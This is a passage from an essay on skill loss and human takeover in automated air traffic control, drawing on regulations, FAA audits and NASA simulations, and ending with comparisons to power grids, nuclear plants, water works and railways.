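In the model, the organisation with the best checker isn't being careless, because it foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from the errors it misses. If checkers are out of action a fifth of the time, this organisation misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only while the checkers are out of action, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other organisation misses 23.0%.

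Control-room software fails much less often than that, so the same reasoning would justify keeping even less skill. If a period is a month, the recovery shown in the right-hand columns would be too slow to help much, because a controller with two converging aircraft has only the skill they had when the software failed.

A provider could instead set a minimum level of skill that applies whenever the checker fails, however rarely that happens. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always being able to catch at least half of the errors unaided. This adds no cost for organisations with the two weaker checkers, which already keep enough skill, but raises costs by about 15% for the one with the best checker. Without this minimum, an organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when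 the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

Accepting more false alarms also helps. If the organisation with the best checker accepts them in 20% of sound cases during a failure, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. A controller could similarly separate every doubtful pair of aircraft. But 18 aircraft make 153 pairs, so a 20% false-alarm rate across all of them would mean about 30 needless interventions, compared with about eight at 5%. The real numbers would be lower because controllers rule out most pairs at a glance, but each extra clearance still takes time that a controller may not have during a takeover.

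### What the model assumes

In the model, people know when the checker has failed, and errors are equally common whether or not it is working. Neither is certain in a control room, where the checker can fail silently and the fault that stops its warnings may also corrupt the flight data. The model also covers only whether people detect an error, not how quickly they do so, whether they can find a safe clearance, or whether they have kept track of the traffic.

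The main result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools make expert judgement more valuable. In the model, this can happen when the organisation allows very few false alarms, below about 2.3%, and detection is poor. Training can also replace the practice lost to automation, if the organisation pays for it. The model therefore shows that a well-run provider has a reason to let controllers' skills decline, even if nobody is complacent, but not that better software must weaken those skills.

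### A reserve that lasts until training takes effect

Promising to retrain people after a failure does not protect anybody until the training takes effect. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill in each period without practice, and training that starts when the checker fails first counts four periods later. If the organisation starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods. To have at least 1 throughout, it needs

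starting skill = 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

From there, skill falls to 1.235, 1.111 and then 1. In general, the starting level is the required level divided by s^(d − 1), where s is the share of skill that survives each period and d is the delay in periods. The organisation needs less skill at the start if people already in training will qualify during the gap, or if working without the checker keeps skills up.

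That last condition matters for controllers, because those who take over a sector start practising at once, and most failures last only minutes or hours. The same arithmetic is more useful for deciding how often they need refresher training. If the only practice is a refresher, skill has to stay above the required level until the next one:

| Skill lost each month | Needed after a refresher every 3 months | Needed after a yearly refresher |
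|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 3.54 |

If controllers lose 2% of their skill a month, a yearly refresher could be enough if it leaves them about a quarter better than they need to be. If they lose 10% a month, it would have to leave them with more than three and a half times the required skill, which is hardly realistic. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth for licensed controllers.

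Gan and Gan suggest measuring the loss of skill by testing the same people repeatedly without the checker. This takes many cases. With 100 errors and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8, which is larger than the 0.37 that the organisation with the intermediate checker would lose in one period. A provider would have to wait longer between tests, use more cases or pool the results of many controllers. It is feasible to have each controller judge 200 pairs of aircraft, since each pair can be a short exercise, but not to stage 200 full takeovers for each one.

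### Rules that count practice

Some regulators already set practice floors, which require a minimum amount of recent work.

| Job | Minimum | What the minimum does not test |
|---|---|---|
| UK controllers | 14 hours of controlling a month | Whether they can separate busy traffic without the usual software |
| US airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in 90 days | Whether they can navigate without the computer or handle an unexpected failure |
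| US reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Whether they can respond to an emergency that did not come up on those shifts |

The 14 hours a month that Procter and Rouncefield report come to 168 a year, or about 11% of the time of a controller who works 1,500 hours a year. Software could run the sector for the rest of that time without the controller breaking the rule. The rule would lose most of its value if hours spent supervising the software also counted as controlling.

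Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*, pilots may do their three take-offs and landings in an approved simulator. According to FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, a pilot who falls short has to requalify, supervised by a check airman, an experienced pilot who examines others. Requalifying tests more than the routine take-offs and landings that keep a pilot current, because it has to include an engine failure during take-off and an instrument approach to the lowest permitted height.

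Meeting the landing minimum does not show that skills are intact. Even the long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment had been landing about seven times per 90 days, more than twice the American minimum, yet the long-haul pilots were the less accurate group.

The reactor rules come closest to protecting the ability to take over, because they combine the minimum with tests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires operators to pass written examinations and a yearly operating test. They must also practise handling some events every year, including loss of reactor coolant and loss of electrical power, and others every two years, including failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Plants may use a simulator for this practice if it behaves like the real plant and has a similar control layout.

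An operator who misses the quarterly minimum must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague before returning to duty, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers. This requirement would also make sense for controllers returning to manual work, because it covers knowledge of the current system as well as skill.

A single number will not suit every workplace, and the reactor rules allow for this. Operators of non-power reactors, such as those used for research, need only four hours a quarter. *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, part of a rule published in March 2026, requires each plant with certain new types of power reactor to run its own training, examination and proficiency programmes. Like the older reactor rules, Gan and Gan's proposal would combine a minimum amount of unaided work, a periodic unaided test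 and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. However, they would set the minimum by the number of errors people must be able to catch instead of by hours.

### Advice to fly by hand, and nobody counting

American aviation has also tried encouraging practice. In *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013), the FAA warned airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It advised them to let pilots fly by hand in normal service as well as in training, for example when workload was low, but to have them keep using automation when workload was high or a procedure called for the autopilot's precision. It also noted that pilots in the enlarged crews used on long flights may get little practice.

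Three years later, the department's internal auditors could not tell whether this had made any difference. Department of Transportation OIG's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported that figure. The auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and found that only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

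Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Although the policy's wording was much like the FAA's advice, it left pilots almost no opportunity to practise.

Training did not clearly make up for this. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. A pilot who examined others for the FAA said most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to avoid mistakes. A pilot could therefore do well on the test without showing whether they could fly well by hand.

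The FAA accepted the auditors' recommendation to set standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice. It replied that a 2013 rule had already added manual exercises to pilot training. The auditors left the recommendation open because the agency had not explained how it knew that these exercises would be enough.

Since then, training requirements have become more specific, but flying by hand in normal service has only been advised. Airlines had until 2019 to include manual exercises in their training, such as slow flight, stall recovery and flying without reliable speed readings, which the Air France copilots had never practised at high altitude. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, but advised airlines against quotas such as 10 hours a month unless they had scientific evidence for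 them.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is still in force but not binding, repeats that advice and says, without giving a figure, that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of their flying time. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) says that some airlines in Europe require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. A later audit by the US Department of Transportation OIG surveyed aviation authorities in other countries and found that their requirements on automation also varied.

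The FAA has good reason to be wary of quotas. Nobody knows whether 10 hours a month is too much or too little, and a pilot who is short of hours near the end of the month might fly by hand in unsuitable conditions. But an airline can record manual flying without setting a quota. Service providers should start recording manual work before they automate more of it. Otherwise, like the auditors, they will have no baseline for measuring how much practice controllers have lost.

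### Handing work back during a shift

Giving controllers some manual work in every shift would spread practice more evenly than a yearly course. The best support for doing this comes from the studies in which pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand. Those studies compared different pilots, not different practice schedules, so they can't show whether a controller needs ten minutes of manual work a day or two hours.

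A 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy comes closer to testing a practice schedule. Volunteers did several simulated flying tasks at once while software monitored the engines and sometimes missed faults. Some volunteers took over the engine monitoring for a while midway through the session, then gave it back to the software. Afterwards, they caught more of the faults that the software missed than volunteers who had left the monitoring to it throughout.

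This is good evidence that a spell of manual work can help people monitor automation better. It is weaker evidence about skill decay, because the benefit appeared within a single session and the volunteers had no time to forget a skill they had used for years. A controller might need longer, harder spells of manual work to stay skilled than to stay alert.

Each time a controller takes back a few aircraft in real traffic, they may also misjudge what the automation is still doing, as the Asiana crew did. Handing back a whole sector at a planned time would be clearer, with the software's clearances already on the screen and a colleague available to help.

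Another option is to vary the amount of automation with the controller's workload. The National Research Council panel recommended considering "adaptable" automation, which users adjust themselves, if software was going to make many of the decisions. The panel expected this to help with workload, complacency and manual skill. In "adaptive" systems, the software makes the adjustment, for example by taking over tasks when the controller seems overloaded.

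Under either arrangement, if the software takes more of the work whenever traffic is heavy, controllers practise only on light traffic. They will then be least prepared for a failure at the busiest hour, when they have the least time to respond. Workload may also be the wrong signal for when a person needs to become more involved, since it did not predict slow responses in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues.

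For tools that recommend a single solution, the panel suggested the easier measure of having the controller still carry it out manually or by voice. Having to speak the clearance encourages the controller to look at it. This is better than pressing a button to approve, but it mostly exercises the radio work, because the software still finds the solution.

Procter and Rouncefield suggest that controllers rotate between roles, keep controlling traffic by hand, and train in the agents' methods and limits. They say these measures may help, but did not test them. Maastricht's plan for ARGOS would provide a form of rotation if the same controllers supervised simple traffic at night and worked complex traffic by hand during the day. This benefit would shrink as the software took over more of the daytime traffic. Rotation is also harder to arrange because controllers must qualify separately for each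 sector.

### Failures that trainees do not expect

In a simulator, controllers can practice handling heavy traffic and dangerous failures without risk to passengers. Some evidence from other fields suggests that this works. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education, in which simulation with deliberate practice (repeated exercises aimed at improving a particular skill) produced better results than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the full range of cases in everyday work.

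Predictable exercises have been a problem in pilot training. The auditors' 2016 report describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the form used in training and in less predictable circumstances. The study found that what pilots had learned in training might not carry over well to real flights. They had practised responding to a known event, but in a real emergency they would also have to recognise what was happening.

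In its 2022 guidance, the FAA warns that many hand-flying exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not show a pilot's true skill, and it recommends adding unexpected ones. For example, it suggests having a pilot fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without automatic thrust, a steering display or guidance from air traffic control. The agency also wants tests that challenge a pilot's thinking during failures, because it found that errors in manual flying often came from weak cognitive skills.

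A useful programme for controllers would vary both the fault and its timing, because Casner and colleagues' results suggested that practising a few standard surprises may not be enough. In one session the software might stop with a clear alarm, in another it might keep working with an old wind forecast, and in a third it might issue one unsafe clearance in an hour of good ones. Some sessions should have no failure, so that controllers don't learn to expect one every time.

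McKenney argues that simulators should supplement manual work in normal service, not replace it. The expert group he co-chaired concluded that airline training could not be the only way to maintain manual flying skills. The group studied pilots, but McKenney argues by analogy that controllers also need opportunities outside their yearly training to work both with and without automation.

### Paying for practice

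Practice takes controllers away from an already understaffed job. In May 2026, the FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and a target of 12,563 (FAA 2026). It had another 4,000 in training, including about 1,000 who had been certified at other facilities. Certifying a new controller can take more than two years. The agency wants to cut overtime because it can lead to fatigue and burnout.

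If every certified controller spent one more day a month in the simulator, out of about 20 working days, it would take up 5% of their time. That is the equivalent of 550 controllers, or more than a third of the current shortage. Facilities would lose that time immediately but benefit only if the software failed. Managers could easily cancel a training day to cover a shift, and each cancellation would seem reasonable by itself.

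Automation could free time for practice by reducing the number of controllers needed at quiet hours. Maastricht hoped for more simulator time, among other benefits. But if the provider uses the freed hours to reduce staff or handle more flights, they won't be available for training. Better simulators could also save some time, since the FAA expects them to shorten the training of new controllers by up to 27%.

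Switching off conflict warnings to practise in live traffic at busy hours would mean accepting fewer aircraft or more risk, because handling present traffic levels depends on those warnings. The FAA and EASA both list traffic density among the things to consider before a pilot flies by hand. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive hand-flying with passengers on board, and says pilots should understand when they have to use automation, such as in congested airspace.

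Controllers could reasonably practise by hand in light live traffic, with the warnings still running as a safety net, and practise heavy traffic and failures in the simulator. EASA advises airlines to use their flight data to see how manual flying affects precision, and to adjust their policies accordingly. A service provider could compare the safety margins that controllers keep during manual sessions with their results in simulator exercises that include unannounced failures. If the margins stayed good but the simulator results got worse from year to year, the controllers would need harder practice, even if they had all completed their hours.

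## Designs that do not depend on a sudden human takeover

Practice cannot remove all the delay in a takeover. In the earlier example of two aircraft meeting head-on, 60 of the 105 seconds went to noticing the failure, finding out what had stopped, waiting for the pilot, and descending. A controller who thought of the right clearance instantly would still have needed that minute. Some designers conclude that automated traffic has to stay safe for at least a while without a controller.

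### The argument against relying on people

The argument starts from a remark by Bainbridge. If a plant can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers cannot provide one and a failure would do unacceptable harm, nobody should build the plant. For air traffic, the argument has four steps:

1. People cannot protect against a failure that does harm before they can respond.
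2. In dense traffic, some aircraft would lose separation before a controller could take over from failed software.
3. Practice and better displays make controllers faster, but pilots and aircraft still need time to respond, and one controller cannot speak to several aircraft at once.
4. The system must therefore keep aircraft apart by itself for at least as long as a takeover lasts. If it cannot, service providers should not allow traffic that dense.

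Applying Bainbridge's remark about very fast failures to air traffic control stretches it, because Bainbridge's example was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor "rather than an aircraft". For slower failures, Bainbridge suggested that operators could gain time with responses they had practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. If a failure required more actions than a person could take in time, Bainbridge proposed that automation should handle some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

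Air traffic fits that middle case better. A controller can deal with one conflict that is two minutes away, but probably not with six at once. The argument therefore supports automatic protection in the first few minutes after the software stops more strongly than it supports doing without people altogether. How much protection the traffic needs depends on what the software was doing before it stopped.

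### Clearances that stay safe without the software

If software always keeps to ensured separation, no two aircraft are heading for a conflict at the moment it fails. Mallard, the British agent that tests its plans against 15 minutes without radio contact, works on this principle. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Mallard's tests include aircraft due to enter the sector within 15 minutes, so a new arrival should not cause a conflict. Its parallel lanes run 3.5 nautical miles either side of each route's centreline, which keeps aircraft in opposite lanes 7 nautical miles apart, even through turns. Aircraft in the same lane still need different levels or enough distance between them.

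This protection uses airspace. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 40 miles in five minutes and 120 miles in 15. To guarantee 15 minutes, the software has to keep every other aircraft out of the way along the 120 miles, including aircraft it could easily have moved later. Some flights will wait at inefficient levels for a path that a less cautious system would have given them at once.

The guarantee also holds only if aircraft follow their clearances. BAW123 is safe 1,000 feet below AEU666 only if it levels off there. A pilot who mishears the level, or who turns to avoid a storm, can invalidate the plan within a minute.

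### Capping traffic at what people could handle

A service provider could also admit only as many aircraft as its controllers could separate if the software stopped. In *Transforming the NAS*, a 2004 NASA proposal, Erzberger wrote that one controller can safely monitor at most about 15 aircraft in a sector. A strict cap at that number would give up most of the extra capacity expected from automation, but the provider would still gain shorter routes and less routine work.

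The cap can be higher if the last clearances keep aircraft safe for some minutes, because traffic drains away in the meantime. Take the earlier sector, which aircraft need 12 minutes to cross. Suppose clearances stay safe for *T* minutes and neighbouring sectors stop sending aircraft after *d* minutes. If *d* is longer than *T*, new aircraft are still arriving when the protection ends, so the cap stays at 15. Otherwise,

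largest safe number = 15 / (1 − (*T* − *d*)/12)

| Clearances stay safe for | Cap if arrivals stop at once | Cap if arrivals stop after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 15 | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 18 |
| 10 minutes | 90 | 36 |

To double the traffic to 30 aircraft, the provider would need clearances that stay safe for six minutes if arrivals stopped immediately, or nine minutes if they stopped after three minutes. Erzberger's design typically keeps aircraft free of conflicts for ten minutes, but the minimum is five. By this estimate, people could usually recover from a failure at double the traffic, but not in the worst cases.

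The estimate is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that controllers who have been supervising software can immediately handle 15 aircraft by hand. If they can manage only ten, the cap with five safe minutes falls from 25 to 17. It also assumes that the neighbouring sectors are working. If the same fault has stopped their software, aircraft keep arriving and the provider must return to a cap of 15 or fewer.

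Staffing could lower the cap further. Erzberger's mature system would merge three to five sectors into one and carry two to three times the traffic. If each old sector held 15 aircraft, the merged one would hold between 90 and 225, which would take 6 to 15 controllers to handle by current methods. de Rooij (2025) lists a worldwide staff shortage among the problems that people hope automation will solve. A provider that automates for this reason won't have the extra controllers on site when the software fails.

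### A second system to watch the first

Erzberger wanted the proposal, called the Advanced Airspace Concept, to at least double capacity, and so did not want to cap traffic at what people could handle. Two computer systems on the ground, rather than controllers, would keep suitably equipped aircraft apart. They would send instructions by data link, a digital connection that replaces most voice communication.

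The main system predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. For each one, it works out a new path that avoids the other aircraft, creates no further conflict and brings the flight back to its route. After the pilot confirms, the system updates its record of every aircraft's path. Pilots and controllers can propose changes too, but no change takes effect until the main system has checked it against all the others.

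Erzberger expected the main system to need more than a million lines of code, too many for anyone to prove it reliable. The second system, TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment), would have about 20,000. It looks only three or four minutes ahead and mostly orders a climb, a descent or a turn. Its solutions last about four minutes and do not return the aircraft to its route. Those four minutes give the main system time to find a complete solution, and if it finds none, TSAFE issues another short one.

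TSAFE predicts two paths for each aircraft, one from its flight plan and one that extends its present course. It checks all four combinations of paths for any pair of aircraft. This catches some cases in which an aircraft does not follow its clearance. If BAW123 is climbing towards a level just below AEU666, TSAFE also checks what would happen if BAW123 failed to level off, and can warn the pilot or the controller beforehand. When the developers replayed real losses of separation, TSAFE would have given earlier warnings and missed fewer cases than the conflict alert then in use.

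TSAFE would run on separate computers and share no software with the main system. That would protect against the kind of shared flaw that stopped British flight planning in 2023. But both systems would receive the same surveillance data and send their instructions over the same data link, with only a slower link in reserve. If the data put an aircraft 6 miles from its true position, both systems could work as designed and still calculate a turn into another aircraft's path.

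A small shared weakness can cancel much of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose the main system fails to resolve one conflict in 10,000, and TSAFE misses one in 1,000 of those that remain. If the failures are independent, both fail in one conflict in ten million. But if just 1% of the main system's failures come from bad data that also defeats TSAFE, both fail about once in 900,000 conflicts, roughly 11 times as often. These rates are invented, but in general, once the two layers are fairly good, their shared faults matter more than further improvements to either.

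The proposal also left open exactly when TSAFE should step in, which Erzberger called a crucial design issue. Stepping in too early disrupts a plan that would have worked, but waiting too long may not leave the aircraft enough time to turn.

### Collision avoidance and planned degradation

If both ground systems fail, aircraft still have TCAS, their onboard collision-avoidance equipment. TCAS does not need the ground computers, so it is more independent than TSAFE, but it only prevents collisions and does not maintain the separation minimum. It also needs a working transponder, the radio on each aircraft that answers its signals. Ground surveillance relies heavily on the same device, so a transponder failure could weaken all three layers at once. A later analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept found that its risk estimates were sensitive to how often transponders fail, how often conflict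 detection fails, and how well pilots spot other aircraft by eye.

TCAS can also fail when a crew receives contradictory orders, as happened at Überlingen. If software on the ground sends one command by data link while TCAS gives another, the crew needs a clear rule about which to obey. The National Research Council panel asked researchers to look for situations in which two people or systems that must coordinate receive contradictory information.

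Layers work best if the system shuts down its functions in a planned order, so that a fault makes it do less instead of stopping. Engineers call this graceful degradation. If the main system in the Advanced Airspace Concept failed, aircraft would lose their efficient routes, but TSAFE would still keep them apart. If a single aircraft lost its data link, a controller would direct it by voice. The provider could stop new aircraft from entering the airspace while those already inside flew out.

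Bainbridge warned against graceful degradation in computers because gradual decline is hard to catch, and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A system can degrade gracefully and still fail obviously if each step down is abrupt and announced. For example, the controller's screen could show "route planning has stopped, separation is still running". Software that switches to an old wind forecast without alerting the controller does not meet this condition.

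Plans for degradation tend to consider one technical fault at a time. Edwards and Lee, in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, interviewed 12 retired Californian controllers about what had disrupted their work. The controllers described how technical faults, weather and human limits such as fatigue combined and made each other worse. In one scenario, they were asked to imagine a sector with 20 aircraft, a failed data link and a thunderstorm reaching 40,000 feet. Controllers can speak to pilots instead and steer them round the storm, but the storm means they must give more instructions, and each one takes longer by voice.

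The interviews also suggest that automatic protection is most needed against sudden failures, because controllers who see a problem building can change how they work before it becomes serious.

### NASA's tests at two and three times normal traffic

The first test of Erzberger's conflict-solving software with people, at a NASA laboratory, compared three ways of working. In one, participants found their own solutions; in another, they could accept, change or reject solutions the software suggested; in the third, the software worked alone. Four of the nine participants were retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, and the others were pilots or students. Each participant looked after two sectors at once but only had to resolve conflicts, which software detected for them in every run.

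The number of conflicts grew with the square of the traffic, so tripling the number of aircraft produced nine times as many conflicts. The last three columns give the average number of losses of separation in a half-hour run.

| Traffic | Aircraft at a time | Planned conflicts | People alone | People with suggestions | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
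| Double | 60 | 32 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Triple | 90 | 72 | 28.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

At triple traffic, people working without suggestions lost separation almost once a minute. Participants gave up partway through four of these runs and no others, including both attempts by one of the retired controllers. The test did not include a takeover, and a real one would probably have gone worse, because these participants had followed the traffic from the start, nothing surprised them, and the conflict detection kept working.

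The software was not safe enough by itself either. Aircraft lost separation three or four times in half an hour at triple traffic, and once at double traffic. The software stopped searching for solutions when less than two minutes remained, a gap that TSAFE was meant to fill.

Later simulations tested more complete versions. Homola, Prevot and colleagues (2010) had software resolve most conflicts and pass the rest to controllers. In *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, Prevot, Homola and colleagues (2011) simulated three hours of traffic at about twice the normal level, with storms and arrival times to meet. Controllers relieved each other after one-hour shifts. Traffic flowed well in NASA's 2010 simulations, but Prevot, Mercer and colleagues (2011) found shortcomings, including conflicts that appeared at short notice and aircraft that flew into storms.

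The largest comparison took place in 2012. Mercer, Homola and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, describe two weeks of simulated traffic in five sectors near Cleveland. Five managers from the FAA's control centres worked as controllers, in four stages:

| Stage | Peak aircraft per sector | Who separated aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | Controllers, with conflict warnings |
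| Minimum | 22 | Controllers, with a tool for trying out solutions |
| Moderate | 27 | Controllers, with solutions from software on request |
| Maximum | 36 | Mostly software, which called on controllers for exceptions |

In the last stage, the software sent its own solutions to aircraft if those solutions stayed within set limits, such as a delay under 90 seconds or a turn under 60 degrees. Otherwise it marked the conflict in yellow for the controller. When two minutes or less remained, TSAFE sent an emergency turn unless the controller had blocked it.

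The software detected 2,323 conflicts over the whole experiment, and 25 of them ended in a loss of separation. Fifteen of those losses came in the moderate stage, where controllers judged the operation unsafe in 40% of their ratings. The maximum stage had no more losses than the baseline, despite twice the traffic, and controllers rated their workload lowest there.

The worst results came when controllers remained responsible for separation but had more aircraft than they could comfortably handle, even with good tools. This suggests that keeping people in charge is not always the cautious choice. Mercer and colleagues suspect that some of the controllers' own instructions created new conflicts, because the moderate stage had three-quarters of the maximum stage's traffic but nearly as many conflicts. However, the controllers all worked through the stages in the same order, so they had the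 most experience with the simulator in the last stage.

The experiment provides little evidence about takeovers. Controllers dealt with the individual conflicts that the software passed to them while it handled the rest. During the four stages, the experimenters never shut the automation down and left people with 36 aircraft. The controllers rated their awareness of the traffic highest in the maximum stage, but nobody tested what they knew, and people with little to do may feel better informed than they are.

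### Where each side is stronger

NASA's results give supporters of full automation a good argument that people cannot serve as a fallback at very high traffic density. If fully alert people lose separation once a minute at triple traffic, refresher training will not enable them to take over the same traffic without warning. A provider that names them as the safeguard makes them responsible for a failure without making it less likely. The argument is weaker at double traffic, where the same participants resolved most conflicts by themselves.

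Critics answer that unforeseen failures will reach people anyway. Even in Erzberger's design, controllers would manage failures, handle unusual events and separate any aircraft that lost its data link. The storms and late conflicts in the 2010 simulations are examples of cases that designers have trouble covering. In 2009 Dwyer and Landry compared several ways of dividing the work at two to three times normal traffic, and judged that having controllers supervise automation was the most workable. If people have to handle the cases that automation can't, they need the skill and the knowledge of the traffic to do so.

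The National Research Council panel sided with the critics in 1998. Its central premise was that public safety requires a controller who can step in when software fails, or even take over manually. But it also recommended that recovery should not depend on skills that are likely to fade, and it expected manual skills to fade for most of the tasks software might take over. The premise and the recommendation are compatible only if those tasks are not automated, or if something other than manual skill covers the first stage of a failure. The panel preferred the first option for risky decisions, where it wanted software to do no more than suggest a solution, while the layered designs take the second.

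On present evidence, supporters are right that safe clearances and a second system can give people several minutes, rather than seconds, to take over after a large failure, with fewer aircraft to handle. But critics are right that people must still take over. A provider that wants double the traffic and a human fallback therefore has to show that its aircraft will stay safe until traffic falls to a manageable number.

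To shift this balance, supporters of full automation would need tests in which someone corrupts the surveillance data, cuts the data link or feeds both layers a wrong forecast, in several sectors at once, and the aircraft still stay apart until they have left the airspace or landed. A good record in service would also help, but it would take years to build. To show with 95% confidence that both layers fail together less than once in a million hours of running a sector, a provider would need about three million hours without such a failure. With 100 sectors running day and night, that would take almost three and a half years.

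To support their case, the critics would need to show in tests that licensed controllers who had supervised automation for months could recover from unannounced failures at double traffic, with realistic staffing and without losing separation. Records from real operations could also support the critics if they showed controllers regularly catching problems that none of the automatic layers had been designed to handle. If controllers failed the recovery tests even with ten minutes of safe clearances, keeping them as the fallback would mean lowering the cap on traffic.

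## What carries over to AI in power grids and other infrastructure

An air traffic control provider can limit traffic by keeping aircraft on the ground, but it can't pause the ones already flying. Staff who run other infrastructure have different options when something goes wrong, so aviation's findings about people taking over from automation apply to some systems more than to others. Much depends on whether staff can stop the process safely, how fast a failure grows, whether they can shed load (serve less demand for a while), and whether people can still do the work themselves at today's scale.

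*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) compares decisions in electricity, rail and air traffic as part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project. It finds that staff in all three fields make similar kinds of decisions, with rail and air traffic the most alike, but that the consequences differ by field. The table below adds nuclear plants and waterworks. Its answers are general, and individual sites vary.

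| System | Can staff stop it safely? | How fast does a failure grow? | Can they shed load? | Can people do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | No | Minutes, sometimes less | Yes, but aircraft in the air remain | With less traffic |
| Electricity grid | No, stopping it is a blackout | Seconds to hours | Yes, by cutting off customers | Planning and switching, but not the fastest responses |
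| Nuclear plant | The chain reaction, but not the cooling | Seconds to hours | Power output yes, leftover heat no | Slower emergency steps |
| Water works | Usually, while stored water lasts | Often hours | Partly, by limiting use | Often, at smaller works |
| Railway | Usually | Seconds for a collision, hours for disruption | Yes, by cancelling trains | With fewer trains |

### Stopping is not always safe, and slow is not always easy

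In a nuclear plant, control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the reactor still needs cooling because the fuel keeps giving off heat. This heat is about 6 or 7% of full power at first and about 0.5% a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and 15 megawatts a day later.

Designers have dealt with this problem much as Bainbridge advised, by not relying on quick human action. In many nuclear plants, automatic systems can handle the first half hour of an accident. Westinghouse designed a newer reactor, the AP1000, to cool itself for three days without operators or outside power. But extra time does not ensure that operators can tell what the plant is doing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light showed that a relief valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators misread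 the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

Staff at a water works often have more time to correct a fault. In 2021 an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used in treatment, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and reversed it. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes. Whether an intruder or an employee changed the setting is disputed. In September 2024, Arkansas City in Kansas switched its treatment plant to manual operation after a cyber incident and kept supplying water. But the extra time helps only if someone notices the fault. If a sensor shows normal readings while the treatment is failing, the time left to act depends on how soon staff test the water by other means.

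Railway signals normally turn red when they fail, so the immediate danger is smaller than in the air. Getting trains moving again is harder than stopping them. In April 2022 a fault in the planning system of NS, the main Dutch passenger railway, stopped its trains across the country for the rest of the day because staff could not reassign so many trains and crews by hand. AI is starting to be used for this kind of work. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway and learning agents that reschedule trains in simulators. If dispatchers lose the skill of replanning, passengers will mostly face longer disruptions rather than collisions.

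### How a power grid stays secure

Staff in a transmission control room manage the high-voltage lines that carry power across a region or country. They compare the flow on each line with forecasts and decide when engineers can take equipment out of service for repair. If a line is likely to overload, they reroute power by switching other lines, or ask power stations to change their output.

Grid operators' main rule, called N-1, is that the grid must stay within its limits if any one part fails. Suppose three identical lines connect two regions and each can carry 400 megawatts. Together they could carry 1,200, but at that load, losing one would overload the other two. Operators therefore allow at most 800, which two lines could carry alone. This resembles ensured separation in air traffic control, because the next failure does no harm even if nobody acts at once.

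The protection covers only one failure. The two surviving lines carry 800 megawatts, and if another failed, the last line would have to carry all of it, though it was built for 400. Staff have to reduce the flow to 400 megawatts before that happens, and for the most serious limits they have at most 30 minutes under North American rules. That is still far longer than the 131 seconds in the head-on example.

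Other disturbances are much too fast for people. Generators across a grid turn in step, which in Europe gives a frequency of 50 hertz. When a large power station fails, the other generators slow down as they give up some of their energy of motion. At first,

fall in frequency per second = normal frequency × lost power / (2 × stored energy)

If a 50-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 2 gigawatts of generation, its frequency falls by 0.25 hertz a second. With no response, it would reach 49 hertz in four seconds, when grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically. Refresher training could not make a person fast enough to help in that time. Reserves normally stop the fall before it reaches 49 hertz. Many wind and solar farms add little stored energy, so frequency can fall faster as they replace older power stations.

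### Two blackouts at different speeds

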